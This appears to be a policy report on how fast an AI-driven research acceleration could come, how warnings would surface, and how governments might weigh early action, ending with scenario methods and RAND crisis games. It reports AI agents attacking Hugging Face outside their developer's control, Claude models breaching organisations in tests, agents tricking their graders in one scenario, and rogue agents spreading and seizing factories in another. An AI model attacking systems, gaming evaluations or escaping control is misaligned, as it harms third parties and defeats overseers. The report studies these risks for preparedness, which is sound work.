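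Progress might also speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model whose running cost comes from two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. Once that process is cheap, the other accounts for nearly all the cost, so further gains barely lower the total. They think AI could get much better at improving its own code well before it gets better at work whose results are harder to check. However, the physical limits on software seem fairly distant. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after automation. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation amount to less than three.

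### Whether the loop is strong enough now

AI is doing a growing share of research work. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make these ratings. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers were merging roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

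None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. A programmer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and the hundredfold increase may have started from almost nothing. In a METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while staff at Anthropic thought it made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the higher figure is very likely an overestimate.

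They use it anyway to test whether AI progress could now sustain its own acceleration without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from more efficient software) > 1.

The paper sets the return to research, the counterpart of r, at about 1, because software efficiency and the resources going into research have each been roughly tripling every year. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On that scale the last quantity is about 6.5, so the middle quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model scoring one point higher on the index must make research at least about 15 percent more productive.

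Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, productivity rose by an average of about 9 percent per point. An average of 15 percent would have required research to become roughly nine times as productive. Since Cunningham and colleagues chose a figure that probably overstates the gain, their conclusion that the loop has been too weak seems fairly safe for the period as a whole.

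It is less reliable for the present, because they also think each point is now worth more than before. An average of 9 percent could mean 4 percent at the beginning and 15 percent at the end. Chan and colleagues rely on this calculation when they say the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. In a July note, METR (2026) published comments from two of the economists involved, who call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

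The index has not yet sped up. Epoch AI, the research group that produces it, reported in a September 2026 data insight that it had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. AI took over a good deal of research work in that time, so the steady growth is evidence for the frictions. But the index covers only released models, so it might miss a change that began inside the companies during the summer.

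The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli disputes the assumption in most earlier models that a large number of mediocre researchers is equivalent to one excellent researcher. No number of first-year computer science students, he argues, could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. AI therefore has to become capable of a larger share of research tasks and also do more work with each chip. If only its efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest, and if only its range of tasks grows, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work.

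Each kind of improvement has its own version of r:

efficiency return = λη/β,
capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β).

Here η (eta) measures how quickly better software raises the output of each chip, μ (mu) measures how quickly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ (sigma) measures how far progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. The returns to capability and efficiency must both exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The conditions for an explosion hold in 49 percent of the simulations.

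The 49 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance of an explosion, because Tadepalli leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which Whitfill and Wu's less encouraging result suggests could be decisive. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress, which is poorly known. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth did, and published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

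This evidence justifies taking a sudden acceleration seriously, but not expecting one. AI companies hold most of the data that would narrow the range of possibilities.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Even with better data, people might not agree that it was time to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued this in 2017, starting with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

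The usual explanation is that people try to look calm while checking whether anyone else is worried, so they see only other calm people. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no equivalent for AGI. He expected signs that it was coming, but thought people would always be able to dispute what they meant until somebody had built it.

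Yudkowsky had historical reasons for expecting little warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to a breakthrough could not foresee it, outsiders had even less chance. Yudkowsky also noted that machines tend to pass famous tests by easier routes than anyone expected. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about computers, but they also learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

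Breakthroughs that surprised experts are easy to remember, but a list of them leaves out the technologies that arrived late or never. The smoke experiment is also an imperfect guide to how governments would behave. Nobody had given the students the job of watching for fires, but a government can appoint inspectors and tell them in advance what to do. Companies have tried to build this kind of alarm by writing if-then commitments.

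Events in 2026 count against Yudkowsky's claim that people in the field stay quiet for fear of looking foolish. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have signed a public statement about the pace of automated research, and the head of Anthropic has called for slower development. The social barrier to speaking out has become much lower, at least among people who work on AI.

The other part of Yudkowsky's argument has held up better. He imagined sceptics in the final years pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has now written one that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Neither this nor the Hugging Face incident settled the debate. Amodei takes the incident as a reason to slow down at once, while others can regard it as a badly secured test. People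 can now discuss the danger openly, but they still don't agree on how close it is or what would prove it.

The argument is hard to refute, though, because any disputed warning seems to confirm it. Governments also don't need complete agreement to act, since legislatures often pass laws over objections. The warnings of 2026 have already led companies to pause training and admit outside evaluators. A warning can therefore be useful even if people dispute it, though the response will usually be slower and weaker.

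### What outsiders are entitled to know

Governments need some evidence to act on, even if it is disputed. Chan and colleagues argue that reporting rules leave gaps around a company's own AI research, citing California's and New York's laws on advanced AI, the European Union's code of practice, and a study by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper. OpenAI's compliance framework, for example, covers internal models only where one might get around human oversight. It would not cover a model that made research five times faster without posing that risk, even though such a model could begin a sudden transition.

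Companies have filled part of the gap voluntarily. Anthropic published its August figure in mid-September, so outsiders waited only a few weeks. But Anthropic chose the measure and the date, and it could stop publishing at any time. Companies also report different things, which makes it hard to compare them or to notice that one has pulled ahead.

In March 2026, Chan and four co-authors published a study of how to measure research automation. They want companies to report standard figures on spending, AI's share of the work and the pace of progress, which would help governments judge whether an explosion is likely and notice if one begins. They also want companies to explain how they decide to use AI more widely in their own research, where it influences important decisions and who oversees it, and to report incidents involving internal systems.

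The share of work that AI performs is the easiest of these figures to publicise and perhaps the least informative. It could reach 90 percent without progress speeding up, if the remaining 10 percent limited the pace. Figures on spending and efficiency would be better evidence about r. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, although it is one of the main inputs they need to estimate the loop's strength.

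### How long people took to notice the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident shows how quickly a serious event inside a company can become known. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give most of the dates. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. It published a first account before the end of the month.

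The victim told the public about the attack four days before the developer knew that it was the likely source. An independent investigation that METR and Redwood Research published on 26 August found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined in. Although so many took part, the people best placed to stop the agents did not learn what the agents had done until nine days after the attack began.

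In some ways this is encouraging. The public learned of the attack within five days and had an independent account within seven weeks, so D and E in the earlier inequality were short. But outsiders heard so soon largely because the agents attacked another company, which detected the attack and disclosed it. If the same agents had spent July making OpenAI's research much faster, there would have been no victim to report it.

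Discovery can take much longer, as Anthropic's record shows. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July the company disclosed three intrusions from misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic may have used some of that time to investigate properly, but outsiders did not know about the intrusions in the meantime.

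Delays like these are tolerable at the present pace of AI progress. The independent report on the Hugging Face attack appeared 46 days after the attack began. If progress were ten times faster, AI would have advanced in that time as much as it now does in about 15 months, and the models under investigation would have been long out of date.

### Observations that would favour each side

The most informative evidence on speed would compare progress with the resources behind it. If the doubling time for software efficiency fell from 4.5 months to three while staff and computing power grew no faster than before, that would support the view that the transition will be sudden, especially if several companies reported it and outside auditors had checked the figures. The case for strong frictions would be much better than it is now if AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from 26 to 60 percent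 and the doubling time did not change.

Companies could also test directly how much computing power matters. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and measuring what each team achieves. A cheaper version would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped nearly as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop an acceleration. If it helped very little, millions of AI researchers might achieve less than one would expect from their number.

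People who expect to be warned would have a stronger case if developers detected several serious incidents themselves, before any outsider was affected, and reported them within days. It would also help their case if independent evaluators working inside the companies found nothing important that the companies had left out. Their case would be much weaker if the public next learned of a large jump in research automation from a leak or a lawsuit, or if a company stopped publishing its automation figures as they rose.

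## The costs of acting too early and too late

The less warning people expect of a sudden transition, the more it makes sense to spend on protection in advance. How much more depends on how much the protection costs, how well it works, how likely the transition is, and how bad it would be. Nobody knows these quantities well, but simple arithmetic shows how they combine.

### A rule for acting or waiting

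Suppose a government is considering a single measure, such as much stricter security for AI companies' data centres. Let p be the chance of a sudden transition over the next decade, and let L be the loss if nobody has prepared for it (in the earlier inequalities, L was a delay). The measure costs C and prevents a share q of the loss. Let w be the chance that a sudden transition, if it comes, gives enough warning to put the measure in place at the same cost and with the same effect as acting now.

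If the government acts now, it pays C whatever happens, and it still suffers part of the loss if the transition comes. Its expected total cost is

C + p(1 − q)L.

If the government waits and no transition comes, it pays nothing. If a transition comes with warning, it pays C and suffers the reduced loss. If a transition comes without warning, it suffers the full loss. The expected total is

pw[C + (1 − q)L] + p(1 − w)L.

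Acting now is better when the first total is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

pqL(1 − w) > C(1 − pw).

The left side is the expected loss that only early action can prevent. The right side is the cost of the measure, slightly reduced because a government that waits may have to pay for it anyway.

If p = 0.1, q = 0.3 and L = 1,000 in any unit, the highest cost worth paying now is 30 if there is never any warning (w = 0), about 15.8 if w = 0.5, and about 3.3 if w = 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative, but two people who agree on how likely and how bad a sudden transition would be could differ ninefold on what to spend today because they disagree on how likely a warning is.

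The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive before risks or benefits become permanent, and whether anyone can speed up its collection. The rule can be used to calculate what faster collection is worth. If the measure costs 20 and w is 0.5, the government waits. A reporting law that raised w to 0.9 would lower the expected cost of waiting by 0.1 × 0.4 × (300 − 20), or 11.2. In this simple model, the law is worth nothing to a government that has already acted, so people who prefer to wait have the most reason to pay for reporting.

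### False alarms and late responses

The rule already counts the nine cases in ten in which the government acts early and no transition comes. It leaves out false alarms, in which a government waits, sees what looks like a warning, and pays for the measure although no transition is coming. If f is the chance of a false alarm when there is no transition, the highest cost worth paying in advance becomes

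pqL(1 − w) / [1 − pw − (1 − p)f].

With w at 0.5 and f at 0.2, this is about 19.5 instead of 15.8. If f is also 0.5, alarms are equally common whether or not a transition is coming, so they carry no information and the figure returns to 30. False alarms therefore strengthen the case for acting early, because they increase the losses from waiting. A government might also stop responding after a few false alarms, which would lower w and have a similar effect.

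Late measures may also work less well. If w were 0.5 and the measure averted only half as much when the government adopted it after a warning, the highest cost worth paying now would be about 23.7.

On the other hand, people may have better tools later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme version of this idea as an objection to its case for preparing now. The objection is that people should work on aligning superintelligence and leave most other problems until afterwards, because an aligned superintelligence could solve them and a catastrophically misaligned one would make the preparation pointless. But this argument applies only to problems that arise after superintelligence and can still be solved then. If a company took control of a government during the transition, it might not be willing to use superintelligence to help return that control.

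### Keeping a choice open

When a step is permanent, the possibility of learning more is a reason to delay it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, which people can still develop later if they wait but cannot easily restore once they have built on it.

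Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose a company can publish today, or offer the model online for a year and then decide. Publishing today brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, publication is worth 60 if the model is harmless, which has a probability of 75 percent, and −100 if it is dangerous. Publishing today is therefore worth 10 + 45 − 25 = 30 on average, which is better than never publishing. But if a year of use would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the company could wait and publish only if it is harmless, which is worth 45 on average.

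A company that ignored what it would learn would value waiting at only 20, because it would assume it was going to publish anyway. The difference of 25 is the quasi-option value, which is what the information is worth to someone who can still act on it. This value exceeds the 10 that the company loses by waiting. The reasoning holds even if the company is not averse to risk.

Quasi-option value, the value of keeping options open while we learn more, counts against handing AI research over to AI systems if people could not easily take it back. It counts equally against a permanent ban or a regulator whose powers nobody can repeal. A company or a government can make either mistake, and each may seem cautious to people who consider only one kind of risk. Delay also causes irreversible losses, because some people would die waiting for a cure.

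The case for waiting also depends on people learning something in the meantime. If researchers can learn how a system behaves only by building it, waiting to build it keeps the choice open but produces little information.

### Bostrom's calculation of the best delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to dangerous heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure, so doing nothing is not safe either.

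His simplest calculation counts only the interests of people who are alive today. An AI catastrophe kills everyone at once. Success lowers death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which raises the average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If x is the chance of catastrophe, launching superintelligence immediately gives people more expected years than never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

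which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Let P be the current chance of catastrophe and r the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, 2.5 percent, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, about 0.07 percent. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

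rP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

The left side is the safety gained by waiting, and the right side is roughly the share of people who would die in the meantime and miss a successful launch. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the two sides are almost equal at the start, so the best delay is only eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays for a range of cases:

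| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough to remove most of the risk, and if it is very slow, even a long delay reduces the risk only a little.

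Bostrom also tries versions in which people value the near future more, expect a better life after success, or dislike gambling with their lives. With moderate settings for all three, the best delay in the 20 percent case is 1.1 years, and the launch still carries a 17.9 percent chance of killing everyone. Few governments would knowingly accept that risk, but the result follows from weighing a possible 1,400 years of life against 40.

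In a more detailed version of his analysis, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He therefore recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in five years with an initial risk of 20 percent. The best plan in that case is to speed up development, pause before deployment, and still launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

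Bostrom's plan to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it is almost the reverse of Christiano's advice to slow down now. It requires somebody to hold a finished system for a year or more without deploying it, losing control of it or letting anyone steal it. Christiano doubts that developers could do this, and if he is right, rushing to build the system gives up much of the time needed to prepare for the pause.

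Another version adds safety tests and bases the launch decision on their results. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. The gain is at most 3.6 percent because he assumes that tests are rare and fairly crude. In one scenario, the average wait rises from 3.9 to about 5 years and the risk at launch falls from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, good results allow a launch about two years earlier on average, at a slightly higher risk. These results are a numerical example of the advantage that Arrow and Fisher described, since a fixed launch date cannot take account of new evidence.

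The most disputable assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only existing people count. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best if future generations count too, as he argued in 2003. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes humanity's point of view and finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble, far below Bostrom's 97 percent. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should, which is worrying if such people run the AI companies. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reply apparently by Bostrom says he would not argue that this narrow stance is the correct one.

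The Swedish statistician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Haggstrom's description fits much of the paper, since in many of its scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI sooner. The paper also assumes that radical life extension will not come before superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that if effective anti-ageing treatments were coming anyway, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years.

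### What else delay can cost

A restraint on AI can also do harm by giving someone too much power. A regulator might spare a favoured company, and an expensive licence could protect the largest companies from new competitors. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security might move research into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. He also points out that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, progress may jump when it ends. A pause meant to prevent a sudden transition would then cause one. These harms belong in C even though nobody can measure them exactly, so C may be very large even for a restraint with a small budget.

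Rivals may also catch up with a developer that pauses alone. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower overtakes the paused leader after about 12 months. That figure is close to an assumption, because the follower starts six months behind and the model's settings were chosen to produce a 12-month catch-up.

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause must begin before the risk passes an agreed ceiling, last long enough to keep the risk below it when work resumes, and end before the developer loses its lead. In the paper's scenario, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of safety research, but the developer would lose its lead after 12 months, before it could safely resume. These numbers depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody can yet measure well, but they show why a pause might need to include the developer's rivals.

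*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of countries acting alone. In its model of two competing states, pausing is a state's best choice if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, even if the other state continues. But this holds only if the state's own pause makes the catastrophe less likely.

### False alarms in other fields

Critics of precaution often claim that regulators act on imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They collected 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the activity did not pose that risk.

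| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody had regulated it | 11 | Claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| The critics had considered too few risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid warranted precaution.

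The 88 cases are a list of complaints, most of them from only four publications, rather than a sample of regulations, so four in 88 doesn't measure how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. A list of complaints should contain an unusually large share of false alarms, which makes the low count more impressive, but it also misses every needless rule that nobody complained about. The strict definition of a false alarm also excludes the 32 unsettled cases, some of which may yet prove to be false alarms, and measures that addressed a real risk but did more harm than good.

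The evidence is weaker for Hansen and Tickner's further claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. The agency's earlier volume of case studies covered only missed dangers, and nobody searched for both kinds of error in the same way. The review does show that many well-known stories of regulatory panic are wrong or unproven.

A similar review of AI policy would be harder. If governments slowed AI and no catastrophe followed, the slowdown might have prevented one or been unnecessary. Scientists could keep testing saccharin for decades, but nobody could rerun the AI transition without the slowdown to find out which was true.

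The swine flu case shows how acting early can do harm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population and asked Congress for $135 million. The expected epidemic never came. Health officials vaccinated about 40 million people, then stopped because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

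Given what officials knew at first, the decision was more reasonable than its reputation suggests. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have averted half of a loss that size, and assuming no usable warning, spending $135 million would have been worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent. Lawsuits and state spending brought the total to roughly $225 million, which raises the required chance to about 12 percent. Neither cost figure includes the deaths from side effects, which illustrate Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks of their own.

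A member of the government's advisory committee suggested the alternative of making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. By some accounts, a few members discussed this during a break and rejected it because delivery would take too long. In effect, they judged w to be close to zero. They had some reason to, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached patients before large outbreaks began.

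But the committee never properly debated the idea, and later evidence made it look better. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, only four developed even minor symptoms. Manufacturing the vaccine was slow and harmed nobody, so officials could have paid for that without committing themselves to injections, which could begin quickly but could not be undone. Officials reconsidered the programme as evidence came in, but went ahead with it.

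### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A rule that multiplies probabilities by losses can seem to justify any sacrifice if someone describes a large enough disaster. If p is one in a billion, q is 0.3 and L is a million billion, pqL is still 300,000, and the government should accept almost any ordinary sacrifice. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet.

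People worried about AI reply that the probabilities are not tiny. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, taken from surveys of experts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, posted in 2025 but based on a survey from 2012 and 2013, asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answer gave a 10 percent chance that it would happen within two years, and the median among leading AI researchers was 5 percent. That question was about speed rather than harm, but even before modern AI, few of these experts treated the chance of a rapid transition as tiny.

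The reply is sound but limited. If the probability is 5 or 15 percent, a government doesn't need an astronomical L to justify serious spending. But these probabilities are opinions, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* warns of significant uncertainty in the studies behind its figure. The estimates are good enough to show that the danger deserves attention, but too rough to justify a precise price for avoiding it.

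The problem of tiny probabilities can also arise through q. The chance of catastrophe might be 10 percent, while a particular reporting form reduces it by only one in a million. If L includes trillions of possible future people, even that reduction makes the form seem worth almost any cost. If L includes only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the same reduction saves about 8,000 lives on average. That is a large benefit for a form, but a government could still compare it with other ways of saving 8,000 lives.

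## Scenario methods: how they work and how well they have done

A government can ask what it would do if a sudden transition began, even if it cannot say how likely one is. Methods for doing this include scenario planning, which considers several futures, and backcasting, which starts from a future that people want and works back to the present. A crisis game gives players an emergency and makes them decide what to do. A dated narrative forecast tells one story, month by month, as its writers' best guess. Only the dated forecasts make claims that events can prove wrong, so the other methods are harder to grade.

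### Several futures side by side

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces scenario analysis to the 1960s and to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the research organisation RAND. The method became famous, and popular in business, through its use at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work in the early 1970s. His team described futures in which the exporting countries restricted supply, rather than trying to predict the price of oil, and pressed Shell's managers to think about what they would do. When the oil crisis came in 1973, Shell did much better than its competitors. However, this is one success at one company, and Wack himself published the best-known account of it.

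In the textbook version of the method, a team starts with a decision it has to make and lists the forces that could affect the outcome. It ranks them by importance and uncertainty and keeps the two that score highest on both. These become the axes of a grid, and the team writes a story for each of the four quadrants. It then tests its plans against all four stories and picks signposts, early events that would suggest one of the futures is arriving. A ministry preparing for transformative AI might choose as its axes the speed of progress and how much of it outsiders can see. A plan to legislate once problems appear could work in the slow, visible future and fail in the other three.

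The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five AI scenarios in July 2025. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, place them on a diagram with the speed of progress on one axis and the concentration of development on the other, mainly to show how the scenarios compare. The team built the scenarios using morphological analysis, which involves listing the main uncertain factors, giving each several possible values, and looking for combinations that make sense together. Outside experts commented during the process, and the team also sought informal feedback from other scenario writers, including those behind the forecast *AI 2027*. This probably improved the scenarios, but it also means that any agreement with *AI 2027* is not independent confirmation.

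In one of the five scenarios, The Plateau, companies run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. The story has two endings. If one company's last enormous training run disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes a cheap, useful tool. If the run succeeds, a rival publishes the weights of a similar model, a research group breaks its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and town governments. So even a minister who is confident that progress will be slow has something to prepare for. The other scenarios include domination by a few companies, competition between states, and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI.

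In The Plateau, Özcan and colleagues imagined progress flattening further by late 2026. Epoch AI's capability index was still rising at its usual rate in September, so the scenario now deserves less weight. But it is not a failed forecast, because the scenarios are not predictions, and a scenario set can seem accurate as long as one of its scenarios comes close to what happens.

The stories are useful only if people test their plans against them. CISA's *Scenarios Workshop Facilitation Guide* (2023), from the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, shows one way to do this. On the first afternoon, participants flesh out a scenario, identify risks and propose ways to reduce them. On the second, they go through three rounds of a "stress test" involving alternative futures. The second day matters more because almost any plan looks good in the future it was written for.

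### Working back from a chosen future

People who backcast begin with an outcome they want and ask what would have to be in place just before it. They repeat the question until they reach a step someone could take now. They do not have to ask whether the outcome is likely.

"Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a very detailed example. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, explicitly not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act to delay it. The story runs forward year by year, but the AI Futures Project chose the ending first and then looked for a believable route to it.

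Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Neither country will slow down if it suspects the other of racing ahead, so each needs a way to check on the other that works even if the other tries to cheat. That requires knowing where the advanced chips are. New chips are fairly easy to control because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. The main purpose of a backcast is to find early tasks like preparing the monitoring equipment, which would take one or two years and so has to start long before there is a treaty.

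The same reasoning leads the group to conclude that the two countries should get what they want out of the agreement within a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips might reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make it steadily easier to train dangerous AI in secret.

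In Plan A the United States makes only good choices, while all other countries behave realistically. China accepts the deal partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either government a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change. He is right that the agreement would still require trust in the inspectors, the equipment and each side's initial declarations, although the deadline shows that the writers expect it to break down eventually. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary verification systems do not exist yet.

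Another critic, in the discussion after the announcement, worried that researchers might find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspections of large data centres much less useful. Defenders of the plan replied that it includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress. This exchange shows an advantage of backcasting, which is that it gives critics specific claims to challenge, such as a figure for hidden chips, that a general call for cooperation would lack. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the underlying arms control deal as an old and simple idea, and credits the group with trying to work out how to implement it. However, a backcast can be consistent in every detail and still describe a future that has almost no chance of happening.

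### RAND's crisis games

RAND has run a series of games called Infinite Potential, each about a different emergency on the way to AGI. In autumn 2025, Girven of the RAND team introduced the first published results in a post and reported 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. The stated goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the players need no preparation. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

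In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they advise the president on a response. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The players advise the president again and then reconsider their original advice. In some runs they also backcast, asking what anyone could have done beforehand. Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then look for the questions the advice depended on, the abilities players wished the government had, and the plans (RAND calls them playbooks) they wished somebody had written.

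*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario. Players first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted direct government support. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they understood AGI to be. Players who thought that the first country to reach it would gain an advantage favoured aggressive measures, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

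The groups faced the same scenario, so much of their disagreement must have come from beliefs the players already held. This fits the earlier calculation comparing acting with waiting, where the answer depended heavily on the chance of a warning. Prior beliefs can also be dangerous, because officials who wrongly believe they have only weeks may bypass the procedures that would normally catch their mistake.

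Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025, begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

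The players' advice in the first turn depended heavily on whom they suspected. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that would require the United States to deter further moves around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's immediate cooperation to lock down networks. A government cannot easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first few days could rule out the right response. The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres.

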